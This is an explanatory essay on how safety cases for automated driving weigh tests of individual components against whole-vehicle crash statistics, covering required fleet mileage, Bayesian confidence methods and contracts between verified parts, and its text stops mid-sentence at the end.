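# Component-level and whole-system evidence in safety arguments for automated driving

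## The two kinds of evidence and the systems they concern

Automated driving is the use of sensors and software to steer, accelerate and brake a road vehicle. Before such a vehicle carries the public, its developer has to give regulators and its own management a reason to think it is safe. Engineers call the written version a safety argument, or safety case. It is a structured set of claims, each supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

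Component-level evidence consists of test results, proofs or measurements about one part of the driving system, such as how often its pedestrian detector misses someone at 40 metres. Whole-system evidence consists of observations of how the complete vehicle behaves in simulation, on a track or on the road. The best-known example is the number of crashes per million miles.

Both kinds of evidence hold only for particular conditions. Developers define the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is meant to drive as its operational design domain. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, opened in Austin in March 2025. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) reports that it began with a bounded service area and widened it as operating data came in. A crash rate from that area would be weak evidence of how safely the system drives in a snowy city.

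### Supervised and driverless systems

The industry sorts its products by the levels in J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE. At Level 2 the car controls its steering and speed while a human driver watches the road and steps in when necessary. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4 the system does all the driving inside its operational design domain, and no human has to be ready to take over. A level records who is responsible for what, not how well the system drives. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier of safety evidence compiled to win European approval for its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) feature, quotes the standard's statement that a level "expresses the design intention for the feature".

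Under J3016, watching for hazards is part of the driving task. Nebot and Berrio Perez therefore use the term more loosely than the standard does when they write that a supervised car performs 100% of the driving task.

A crash count from a supervised fleet measures the car and the driver together, so it omits errors that the driver corrects in time to prevent a crash. Tesla acknowledges the driver's role by listing the ability to take over among the reasons for its low collision figures. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the route from driver assistance to full autonomy a "false summit", partly because human supervisors may resolve situations that a driverless car would have to handle itself. Waymo has a commercial interest in that view because its rivals are taking this route, but that interest does not invalidate the point about measurement.

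The same software can operate with or without a supervisor. *Wayve and Uber launch autonomous rides in London* (Leggett, 2026) reports that the British company Wayve began offering rides through Uber in London on 3 September 2026, with a licensed private-hire driver aboard to oversee each trip. Tesla's robotaxi pilot in Austin started in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the passenger seat. In early 2026, Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, stated that the service ran without a safety driver, according to a profile published alongside his keynote, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026). Removing the supervisor can remove part of what the earlier evidence measured, even if the software is unchanged.

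### A car ahead brakes hard

Suppose two cars travel at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) with 22.5 metres between them. The front car brakes at 7.5 m/s² and stops after v²/2a = 15 metres, so the automated car behind it has 37.5 metres in which to stop. The automated car brakes at 5 m/s² and needs 22.5 metres to stop once its brakes take hold. Everything that must happen before then has to fit within the remaining 15 metres, or one second at this speed. The numbers are invented, but every automated car has a time limit of this kind.

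A modular stack is a driving system split into parts with defined roles and interfaces. Nebot and Berrio Perez give the usual sequence, and each stage offers something to measure:

- Sensing. Cameras, radar and lidar (which gauges distance with laser light) record the scene. A test can establish their range, and how much of it they lose in rain.
- Localisation. The software places the car on a map, with an error in centimetres.
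- Perception. Sensor data become a list of objects with positions and speeds. The tester wants to know how many tenths of a second pass between the front car's deceleration and a fall in its estimated speed.
- Prediction. The software forecasts where the front car will be over the next few seconds, and the tester compares the forecast with where it went.
- Planning. The software chooses a path and a speed. Given a flawless object list, does it brake early and hard enough?
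- Control. Commands go to the brakes, and a tester can time the lag between the deceleration the software asks for and the deceleration the car achieves.

Engineers can give each stage a share of the second, say 0.3 seconds for perception and 0.2 for the brakes, and test it against that share. If every stage stays within its share and the shares add up to less than one second, the car stops in time, provided that the perceived speed, the forecast and the plan are also correct. This is a compositional argument, which derives a claim about the whole system from claims about its parts and how they connect.

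An end-to-end model is a single network trained to turn sensor data into a planned path or control commands. Training adjusts the whole network at once, so an error in the final output changes even the layers that process raw pixels. In the simplest version, no signal inside the network is designed to represent the front car's speed. A tester can still examine the cameras and the brakes separately, but between them can measure only the time from the first frame in which the front car slows to the network's brake command, and the strength of that command. A car with a result of 1.2 seconds fails, but the tester cannot tell from that result whether the network detected the deceleration late or detected it and then responded too weakly.

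Hybrid designs keep the joint training and add structure to it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes one. An encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and embeddings (lists of numbers whose meaning emerges in training). A slower vision-language model handles rare scenes, such as a vehicle on fire in the road. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate a path, which a separate safety layer checks.

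Here, as in a modular stack, a tester can time the fall in the front car's estimated speed. The tester can also check whether the safety layer rejects a plan that brakes too late. The step from object list to plan is harder to verify. The decoder also receives the embeddings, so the path can depend on something that a correct object list leaves out, and the car can brake properly despite an error in the list. A good score on the objects is therefore weaker evidence about the driving than it would be in a stack where the planner receives only the object list.

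### Replaying the event and living with the result

An open-loop test runs the system on recorded data, so the system's output does not change what happens next. If a human drove in the recording of the braking event and the planner brakes 0.3 seconds later than the human did, the planner's score drops by a few points, but the following frames still show the gap that the human's braking preserved.

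In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change the situation it then faces. The same planner's car now stops 4.5 metres further on, if there is room, and a simulated car behind it must also react. For this reason, Waymo regards replay alone as insufficient and relies on large-scale closed-loop simulation.

The distinction between open-loop and closed-loop testing only partly matches the one between components and whole systems. A tester can score an entire end-to-end model open loop, frame by frame, and can test a planner alone in closed loop by giving it a perfect object list from the simulator. Driving on a track or a road is inherently closed loop. A simulator is also a model, and its traffic may not brake the way real traffic does. Waymo builds its driver, its simulator and the automated critic that grades the driving on the same foundation model. If all three shared an error about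 how other cars behave, it could go unnoticed until the system drove on real roads.

### Three distinctions that people run together

Arguments about these designs often treat three separate questions as one. For example, Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a shift from "modular rule-based pipelines" to end-to-end learning, which suggests that modular systems are inherently rule-based, although they also note that individual modules may use machine learning.

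A system is modular or end-to-end depending on whether someone has defined what passes between its parts and whether the parts train separately. It is hand-written or learned depending on whether its behaviour comes from an engineer's rules or from data. It is inspectable or opaque depending on what a person can learn by examining it while it runs or after it has failed.

A modular stack can consist entirely of learned networks. In *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) find learned methods in object detection, tracking and the prediction of other road users within modular architectures. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) assigns one or more separate AI models to each of sensing, planning and acting. Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive and an early advocate of the end-to-end approach, says in Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous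 Driving 2.0* that anyone competent now uses deep learning in various parts of the stack, and that his rivals may use it in every component. He still contrasts Wayve's approach with their hand-built interfaces, detailed maps and perhaps their hardware. Even if a learned controller replaces the last hand-written one, leaving no human-authored driving rules, each interface can still be tested.

An end-to-end model can produce readable intermediate outputs, such as detected objects or an occupancy map, in addition to its driving decision. Nebot and Berrio Perez reproduce a scheme in which perception, mapping, prediction and planning remain distinguishable but are trained jointly. Wayve's model produces a "safety map" of the traffic around it, according to Shirouzu's July 2026 Reuters report, *Wayve courts automakers with AI driving system that learns like humans*. In the same report, the technology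 chief of Nissan, a Wayve customer, calls the system the most advanced and also "difficult to peer into". Both descriptions can be true, because an engineer can learn something from a map of safe paths about what the network has extracted from the scene, but much less about why it took one path over another.

Modularity does not make a system as interpretable as its reputation suggests. The module boundary makes a learned pedestrian detector's output readable, but the network inside is as opaque as any other of its size. Waymo began with many specialised modules and now calls that arrangement "modular spaghetti", which it says becomes unmaintainable at scale. Kendall says the charge that end-to-end learning is uninterpretable was reasonable five or ten years ago but is no longer true. He also thinks it naive to expect to trace a complex machine's action to a single line of code. He is defending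 his own product, but the second point applies equally to a modular stack made of large networks.

### Where five developers place their systems

The following are the companies' own accounts, from 2025 and 2026, of products they sell or hope to sell.

- Waymo uses a foundation model that trains end to end but also outputs objects and road elements in readable form, according to Waymo, with a separate onboard layer that checks every path.
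- Tesla puts a neural network that imitates good human driving at the core of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla describes as an end-to-end approach and classifies as Level 2.
- Wayve replaces the whole stack with one end-to-end network, as Kendall puts it, and Wayve's *Autonomy for any vehicle, anywhere* presents the software as needing no high-definition maps and as suited to all levels of automation.
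- Mobileye divides the task among components that its engineers develop independently, Mobileye writes, each with its own AI model or models, alongside explicit safety rules that no network has to learn.
- GM combines shared encoders and end-to-end training with readable perception outputs and guardrails that act on the planned path, according to Agarwal (2026), in *Compound AI*, who directs the company's onboard autonomy work.

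The companies' labels are a poor guide to how their systems are built. Mobileye and GM both use the term "Compound AI", but Mobileye means separately developed parts and GM means a jointly trained network with added structure. Grouping systems by joint training alone would put Waymo and GM with Tesla and Wayve. Waymo objects to "pure" end-to-end systems, and its software vice president, Srikanth Thirumalai, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that they cannot meet the company's safety bar.

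### The two positions

On one view, verified components can justify a safety claim about the whole system. Agarwal rates the safety assurance of modular systems as strong because they rely on "certifiable modules that can be independently verified". According to Ullrich and colleagues, fixed interfaces let a developer assure each software service separately and later upgrade one without assuring the entire system again, provided each service meets its specification.

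They also see a limit when two components depend on each other's outputs. In the braking example, the forecast for a car in the next lane may depend on whether the automated car swerves, while the decision to swerve depends on the forecast. The resulting manoeuvre can then be bad even if every value that crosses an interface is permissible.

The opposing view is that only the behaviour of the whole system can justify it. Kendall wants a "behavioral safety case" and expects people to understand intelligent machines through data about them. Tesla builds its European dossier largely from whole-system observations: nearly 2 billion miles under Full Self-Driving in 2025, more than 793,000 miles by its engineering fleet in eight European countries, and over 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six cities. Neither holds this view strictly, since Kendall also asks for a functionally safe architecture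 and Tesla also relies on driver monitoring. Waymo checks individual paths but maintains that nothing can substitute for driverless miles.

The disagreement depends on the residual term, which is the probability that the car fails although none of its listed parts has failed. Anyone who argues from parts has to show that this probability is small, and tests of the parts cannot show that by themselves. Observing the whole car captures failures from every cause, including those in the residual term, but it cannot measure failure rates that are too low to estimate from the available miles.

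The size of the residual term also depends on which parts the analyst lists. If the listed parts of an end-to-end car are its cameras, computer and brakes, almost every driving error falls into the residual term. Adding the neural network to the list shrinks the term, but the network must then meet the requirement to drive safely, and checking that means testing how the car drives.

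## What crash counts from a fleet can and cannot show

An upper limit on a fleet's total crash rate is also an upper limit on the residual term. How low that limit can go depends on how rare the event is and how far the fleet has driven.

### The bound from an event-free record

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death, and let λ be its true death rate per mile. If λ is constant and each mile is independent of the others, the probability of this record is (1 − λ)ⁿ, or about e^(−λn) when λ is small. That probability falls to 5% when λn = ln 20, or about 3. A fleet with a true rate above 3/n would have had less than a 5% chance of producing the record, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper limit on the rate. The record alone does not show that the rate is below 3/n with 95% probability, because that claim also needs a judgement, made independently of the record, about how safe the car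 was likely to be.

The safer human drivers become, the further an automated fleet has to drive to show that it matches them. If the human benchmark is 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, setting 3/n equal to it gives about 238 million miles without a death. In their 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 and arrived at 275 million miles. At the 1994 rate of 1.73, about 173 million would have been enough.

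Crashes are far more common than deaths. If human drivers have 4 crashes of any kind per million miles, a fleet needs only 750,000 crash-free miles to show parity. Kalra and Paddock estimate the human rate at 3.82 per million miles, allowing for unreported crashes.

After one death, the 95% limit rises from 3/n to about 4.74/n, so the fleet in the example must drive roughly 376 million miles instead of 238 million to support the same claim.

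The crash rate is only approximately constant, and miles are only approximately independent. The rate varies with the roads and the weather, and cars that run the same software can all fail in the same snowfall.

### Miles needed to show an improvement

It takes far more driving to show that a fleet is safer than human drivers than to show parity with a clean record. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an automated fleet with a true death rate 20% below the human rate would have to drive about 5 billion miles for an even chance of a statistically significant result, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. If the true improvement were 5%, an 80% chance would take 215 billion miles. The required mileage grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the two rates.

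The table below gives Kalra and Paddock's results in miles, at 95% confidence. The human rates in the column headings are per 100 million miles.

| Claim about the fleet | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than humans, after a record with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
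| 20% better than humans, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

They assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, which would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, noted that 10,000 cars would cover the shorter distance in six weeks. At the same pace, they would cover 11 billion miles in a little over five years and 215 billion in about a century. Waymo's driverless cars had passed 200 million miles by 2026, so testing for parity with human drivers on deaths is no longer unrealistic, but a fleet of that size still could not realistically show a modest improvement.

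### Earlier limits from aircraft software

Engineers faced the same problem in aviation, where a common requirement is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of flight. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude after watching a program run for t₀ hours without failure. On their model, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). The program therefore has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours without failure, so an observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants to claim a million essentially has to believe that claim before testing starts.

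Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA in the same year. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one copy of the system until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. They also tried reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the fall in a program's failure rate as programmers fix its bugs. For one program, they estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to make it reliable enough, and that finding the last one would take some 340,000 years.

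Cars face a looser requirement. At 25 miles per hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about 270 times the aviation figure. A taxi company can also run thousands of copies of its system at once. The impossibility these papers describe therefore does not apply to a claim that a car is as safe as human drivers, but it does apply to stronger claims. To show by mileage alone that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, a fleet would need to drive about 27.5 billion miles without a death.

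### The argument for requiring fleet statistics

Some people conclude that every learned driving system must in the end be justified by crash statistics. Kalra comes close when she writes that "widespread deployment will be the true test". Set out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. Nobody can fully specify safe driving, or prove that a large network meets such a specification.
2. Good results for the parts do not establish a good result for the car, so the evidence has to come from the whole system.
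3. Simulators and test tracks leave out some of what happens on real roads, and nobody knows how much until the cars have driven there.
4. Safety is a low rate of harm, and the only way to establish a rate is to count events over miles.

The point about proof is largely right for neural networks. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, accept that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance and makes operational evidence more important. But they point out that a car can contain a simpler subsystem, such as one that brings it to a safe stop, which engineers may be able to verify by conventional means. Littlewood and Strigini made much the same complaint about hand-written programs, since a proof concerns a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. The argument,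 if sound, therefore counts against every complex driving system, including those that do not use machine learning.

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, agree that combining component tests does not capture a system's true risk. But they tested a complete driver-assistance system in simulation rather than on the road, partly because road tests endanger lives. The accuracy of their risk estimate depends on their model of traffic. An argument that whole-system evidence must come from fleet statistics therefore depends on a premise about how well simulators model traffic.

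The premise about rates conflates measuring a rate with predicting it. Counting is the only way to measure a rate directly, but an engineer can have good reason to expect a low rate before anyone has measured it. The question is then how far a safety argument may rely on that expectation.

### The public is exposed before the evidence arrives

*Driving to Safety* gives a distance of 275 million miles, over which a fleet with the human death rate would kill three people on average. A fleet with ten times that rate would kill thirty on average over the same distance, although its first death would come after about 9 million miles on average and the operator could stop then. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the resulting circular problem, in which only deployment can resolve the uncertainty about safety, but that uncertainty prevents a developer from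 justifying deployment. Test miles with a supervisor aboard resolve only part of the uncertainty.

The usual response is to deploy in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a version that Bishop and colleagues call "confidence bootstrapping". The operator conservatively predicts safe operation over a limited stretch of driving, drives that stretch with a fleet of limited size, and uses the result to support a longer one. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports that Bishop and colleagues consider the practice inevitable, since early safety claims have a real chance of being wrong.

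Littlewood and Strigini's formula, with miles in place of hours, gives a fleet that has driven 10 million miles without a serious crash a 10/11 (91%) probability of driving another million without one. A regulator could allow that million and then review the record. The chance of completing ten such steps without a serious crash is still only 50%, the same as if the regulator had allowed all 10 million miles at once. Allowing the miles in steps limits how far the fleet drives between reviews, but it does not make the car safer.

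It also leaves the first stage unsupported, because no driverless miles have yet been driven that could justify it. Whoever approves that stage has to rely on something else. The strict version of the fleet-statistics view therefore fails, unless its supporters accept that every first deployment is unjustified. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* proposes combining validation, engineering rigour, safety culture and feedback after release. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and regulation that changes as evidence comes in.

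### Giving other evidence a weight

Bayesian inference can take such evidence into account. An assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, then revises those probabilities using the results. When the test produces few or no failures, the revised probabilities depend heavily on the starting ones, and nobody can justify a complete set of starting probabilities for a new car.

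Conservative Bayesian inference requires fewer starting assumptions. In the method Zhao and colleagues developed for cars, the assessor states only a probability θ that the system already meets an engineering goal ε and a lower limit on any real vehicle's failure rate. Many complete sets of starting probabilities fit those two values, and the method uses whichever gives the lowest final confidence.

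For a record without deaths, the worst case has a simple form. With probability θ the car's death rate is exactly ε. With probability 1 − θ the rate lies just above p, the limit that the developer wants to rule out, where an unsafe car is hardest to tell from a safe one. After n clean miles, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

Let p be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and let ε be one hundredth of it. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the car meets the goal ε needs 69 million death-free miles to reach 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than p, while one who starts with 10% needs 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles lies between the two, although their 95% has the different meaning explained above.

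The method requires many more miles once people have died. Zhao and colleagues worked through a case with 43 deaths in which the developer wants to show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. The classical calculation requires about 5 billion miles, while theirs requires 79 billion, even with a starting confidence of 90%.

Evidence about parts enters the calculation through that 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from verifying a simple safety subsystem, from simulation, and from the share of similarly verified systems that later turned out to be free of safety faults. Littlewood and Strigini's paper gives reason for caution about the last of these. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor began with no opinion of it, the probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so it takes eight successes to reach 90%. Establishing that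 all eight were successes takes a long period of operation if the systems are very reliable. The new system also has to resemble those eight, and there is no accepted measure of similarity between programs. Tests and proofs can therefore replace some of a fleet's miles, but their strength as evidence depends partly on the miles that earlier systems drove.

### Each update changes the thing measured

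If a company runs 1,000 cars day and night at 25 miles per hour and releases new software every 30 days, each version drives 18 million miles. If a version has no fatal crashes in those miles, 3/n gives an upper limit of about 17 deaths per 100 million miles, some 15 times the human rate. The company can learn a good deal about each version's ordinary crashes in that time, but almost nothing about its death rate.

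Pooling data from different software versions gives more miles, but it assumes that the changes between versions did no harm. Littlewood and Strigini were unwilling to assume this even for a single bug fix, because a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount. The only remedy they saw was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. Retraining a network is a larger change than a bug fix, since it can alter the car's responses in situations where nobody meant to change them.

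Extrapolating an improving trend does not solve the problem. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, when a human driver took over from the software. In their 2020 paper, they recommend such models for planning a test programme but warn against basing safety decisions on the trend. Improvement also slows. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the mean time to failure less than fourfold.

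A better approach is to ask how sure the developer is that the new version is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues call this probability φ. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support parity from a starting confidence of 90%. If φ is 1, all of those miles count for the new version, and it needs no more. If φ is 99%, it needs about 19 million death-free miles of its own. If φ is 80%, it needs about 170 million, far more than the old version drove.

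That last figure is surprising, given the developer's good record and favourable opinion of the update. The assessor had 90% confidence that the old version met a very strict goal, but believes only that the new version is probably no worse. In the worst case, the remaining 20% of doubt is on the possibility that the old version was almost perfect and the new one is only just unacceptable. The old version's clean record is not evidence against this possibility, because an almost perfect car would have produced the same record. Beyond a certain point, more clean miles from the old version increase the number of clean miles that the new one needs.

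The same calculation applies to a move to a new city, where φ is the confidence that its roads are no more dangerous for the car than the old ones. According to Salako and Muhammad's summary of later work by Strigini and other colleagues, evidence from before a change can support a stronger claim afterwards when the assessor also has some prior confidence that the software is free of faults, which helps most when the new version has driven little.

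None of these methods produces φ, which has to come from other sources such as component tests, simulation, replayed recordings and the results of earlier updates. In this example, the difference between a φ of 99% and one of 80% amounts to about 150 million miles, so a developer who updates often depends heavily on that evidence even when its main claim is a crash rate.

### The fleet and its comparison drivers

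A crash rate shows relative safety only when compared with another rate, and the two often count different kinds of crashes. Google's test cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015 and were in 11 crashes, or 8.5 per million miles. Only four were serious enough to require a report to California's motor vehicle department, which makes 3.1 per million. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, or 3.82 with their allowance for unreported ones. Google's rate for all crashes is more than four times the human rate for reported crashes. Comparing only reportable crashes cuts the ratio to about 1.6, and four crashes are too few to make even that ratio reliable.

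An automated fleet's vehicles and roads also differ from those behind the national death rate. The 2013 rate includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile as the average for all vehicles. Removing them lowers the human rate and raises the mileage an automated fleet needs to show that it matches that rate. Better vehicle design accounts for much of the fall in the US death rate since 1994, so a fleet of new cars should do better than the national average no matter who is driving. A taxi service confined to a few cities also avoids most of the rural roads included in the national figure.

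Analysts can reduce these differences by comparing the fleet with human drivers in similar vehicles on the same roads, using one definition of a crash. The human crash rate then comes from a smaller sample and has its own margin of error. Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as known exactly, but acknowledge that comparing two uncertain rates would require even more miles.

### Minor crashes as a guide to deaths

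A fleet can measure its crash rate within a few million miles, which makes crashes an attractive proxy for deaths. Bishop (2016) argued for this proxy in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, posted to an engineers' mailing list soon after the RAND report appeared. He reasoned that driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags, which stop many crashes from becoming fatal. By his reading of RAND's graph, 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each for a year would be enough to show parity on crashes.

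The death rate equals the crash rate multiplied by deaths per crash, so halving the crash rate halves the death rate if deaths per crash stay the same. At the benchmark rates used earlier, 4 crashes per million miles and 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers have about one death for every 317 crashes.

An automated car may have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. For example, it might almost never scrape a bollard or roll into the car in front, but occasionally fail to detect a stationary lorry and hit it at full speed. If it had one crash per million miles, a quarter of the human rate, and one death for every 50 crashes, its death rate would be 2 per 100 million miles, well above the human benchmark. Yet after 10 million miles its operator would expect about ten crashes and most likely no deaths, and the record would look excellent. Bishop's point about seat belts and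 airbags also doesn't apply to pedestrians.

Injuries are a better guide to deaths than minor crashes are, and they are still common enough to count. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury to show parity with human drivers. The detail in the records also matters. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that either allows the car's planned action or intervenes. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions and four errors, of which two are needless interventions and two are failures to intervene. A coarse log would show only the total of four errors. They find that an assessor using such a log can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious. Crash totals carry a similar risk, so an operator who wants to use minor crashes as evidence about deaths should also record the speed of each impact, who was hit,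 and whether the car had started to brake.

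## Adding up the failure rates of verified parts

A crash often requires several things to go wrong at once. If each is rare, a developer may be able to measure how often each happens separately, with a modest amount of testing, and use the results to calculate a crash rate too low for any fleet to observe. This requires a precise statement of what each part has to do and a rule for combining the parts' failure rates.

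### Contracts between parts

An assume-guarantee contract states the conditions a part relies on and what it must do when they hold. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. It covers 10 metres in the 0.5 seconds it takes to respond to a report of the obstacle, and another 33 metres while braking at 6 m/s². One contract therefore requires perception to report every obstacle while it is at least 43 metres away. A second requires the planner and the brakes to stop the car before it reaches the obstacle, provided the report arrives in time and the road is dry. Together, the contracts imply that the car never hits a stationary obstacle on a dry road at this speed, and neither team of engineers has to know how the other's part works.

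On a wet road the tyres may allow only 4 m/s², and the car needs 60 metres to stop. Perception reports the obstacle at 43 metres, the brakes come on half a second later, and the car hits the obstacle at just over 40 km/h. Both parts have met their contracts. Under the definition in *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), a part breaks its contract only if the assumption holds and the guarantee fails. The braking contract assumes a dry road, so it required nothing here. The developer could demand reports at 60 metres, or make the car slow to about 60 km/h in the rain, but only after someone has noticed that the assumption can fail.

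ScenicProver is a software tool that combines contracts with the evidence for them. If tests show that each of two contracts holds in at least 99.9% of runs, both hold in at least 99.8%. This rule does not require the failures to be independent, because in the worst case they never occur in the same run and their rates add up.

Vin and colleagues applied the tool to a simulated emergency-braking system that takes the median of three distance readings. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow, and the camera has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, at least two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is too. A machine-checked proof covers those conditions, which made up 35% of the cases, and the tool used all its simulation time on the other 65%. After eight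 hours, it could show that the car kept its distance in at least 94.59% of cases, compared with 91.55% when the same time was spent testing the system as one unit.

The gain is real, but the result still allows a failure in one run out of eighteen. It also relies on untested assumptions about the brakes and the speedometer. Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and real roads for future work.

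### Writing a contract for a learned part

Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, so a learned pedestrian detector lacks the specification that a contract needs. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a substitute called a perception contract. This is a set of possible outputs that contains what the real network produces over some part of its environment, and is narrow enough that the car provably stays safe whichever of those outputs occurs. Researchers have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated aircraft landing.

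The proof then depends on the bound on the network's errors being correct. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore adds a separate step in which the developer checks the error model in the environment where the system will operate. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) points out that a contract does not measure how safe the system is when the network violates it. In the paper's example, a vision network for taxiing aircraft performed very differently in bright and dark conditions. The paper proposes estimating the probability of each output for each state of the system.

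A contract can also use the wrong measure of error. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, describe a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 m/s. If perception places the vehicle 5 metres to one side of its true position, the error is less than 3.5% of the distance, but it can change whether the vehicle appears to be in the car's lane, where the car must start braking at 3 m/s², or beside the road, where it need not brake. They propose measuring sideways position in lane widths, so that the score reflects the errors that change what the planner should do.

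Even a well-chosen quantity may be impossible to observe while the car is driving. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, discuss a prototype that must detect pedestrians at a crosswalk. Its safety engineers want to monitor the probability of missing one, but the car cannot count the pedestrians it fails to detect. The detector's engineers can offer only proxies, such as the disagreement between several networks given the same image, along with the weather, the time of day and the vehicle's speed. A safety argument that uses these proxies needs evidence that they rise when the detector gets worse.

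### Multiplying small probabilities

The best-known mathematical case for testing parts is in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, by the Mobileye researchers Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016). "Semantic abstraction" is their name for a modular stack.

The argument starts with a system that a tester can judge only as a whole. Let ε be the highest failure probability per example that the developer will accept, where an example is one input, such as a camera image. The tester has to distinguish a system that fails with probability ε from one that fails twice as often. The worse system fails once in every 1/(2ε) examples on average, so in a test with far fewer examples, probably neither system will fail. The number of examples needed therefore grows in proportion to 1/ε, as it does under the 3/n rule for fleet mileage.

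Next they look inside one sub-module, whose job is to prevent collisions with other vehicles. It fails when a vehicle is in a dangerous position (event D) and the detector misses it (event M):

P(M and D) = P(D) × P(M given D).

If a dangerously placed vehicle is no harder to detect than any other, the probability of missing one, P(M given D), is at most the overall probability of a miss, P(M). Under this assumption, if one image in 1,000 contains a dangerously placed vehicle and the detector misses a vehicle in one image in 10,000, the sub-module fails in at most one image in 10 million. A tester can measure both factors with tens of thousands of images.

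A second sensing channel, such as radar alongside a camera, contributes another factor. Full independence would let the developer simply multiply the two miss probabilities. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua ask for something weaker, that earlier failures raise the probability of the next one by no more than a factor c. If a failure requires T events z₁ to z_T to happen together, then

P(failure) ≤ cᵀ × P(z₁) × … × P(z_T).

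For three events with probability 10⁻⁶ each and c = 1.1, this gives 1.33 × 10⁻¹⁸. (They print 1.34, a slip that changes nothing.)

Suppose a developer tests two channels on 10 million independent examples and neither fails. For m examples without a failure, the 2016 paper's bound on the failure rate is 4 ln(1/δ)/m, where 1 − δ is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, the limit for a system tested as one unit is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. (The 3/n rule gives a tighter 3 × 10⁻⁷.) With two channels, the developer splits the 5% chance of error between them, so each channel's limit is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. Multiplying each limit by 1.1, and then the two together, gives 2.6 × 10⁻¹², which is about 450,000 times lower than the limit for the system tested as one unit on the same 10 million examples. Testing the system as one unit would take about 4.5 trillion examples to reach that limit.

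That improvement depends on c, and the clean record provides almost no information about c because the developer has never seen either channel fail and so can't tell whether the other would have failed too. If the second channel missed just 1% of what the first one missed, the limit would rise to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, more than 5,000 times higher. Experiments are needed to determine how close real sensors come to independence.

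### From sub-modules to the whole car

A car has several such sub-modules, one to avoid vehicles, another to avoid pedestrians, and so on. When the car fails, either at least one of them has failed or none has. Writing g₁ to g_k for the failures of the k sub-modules, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that

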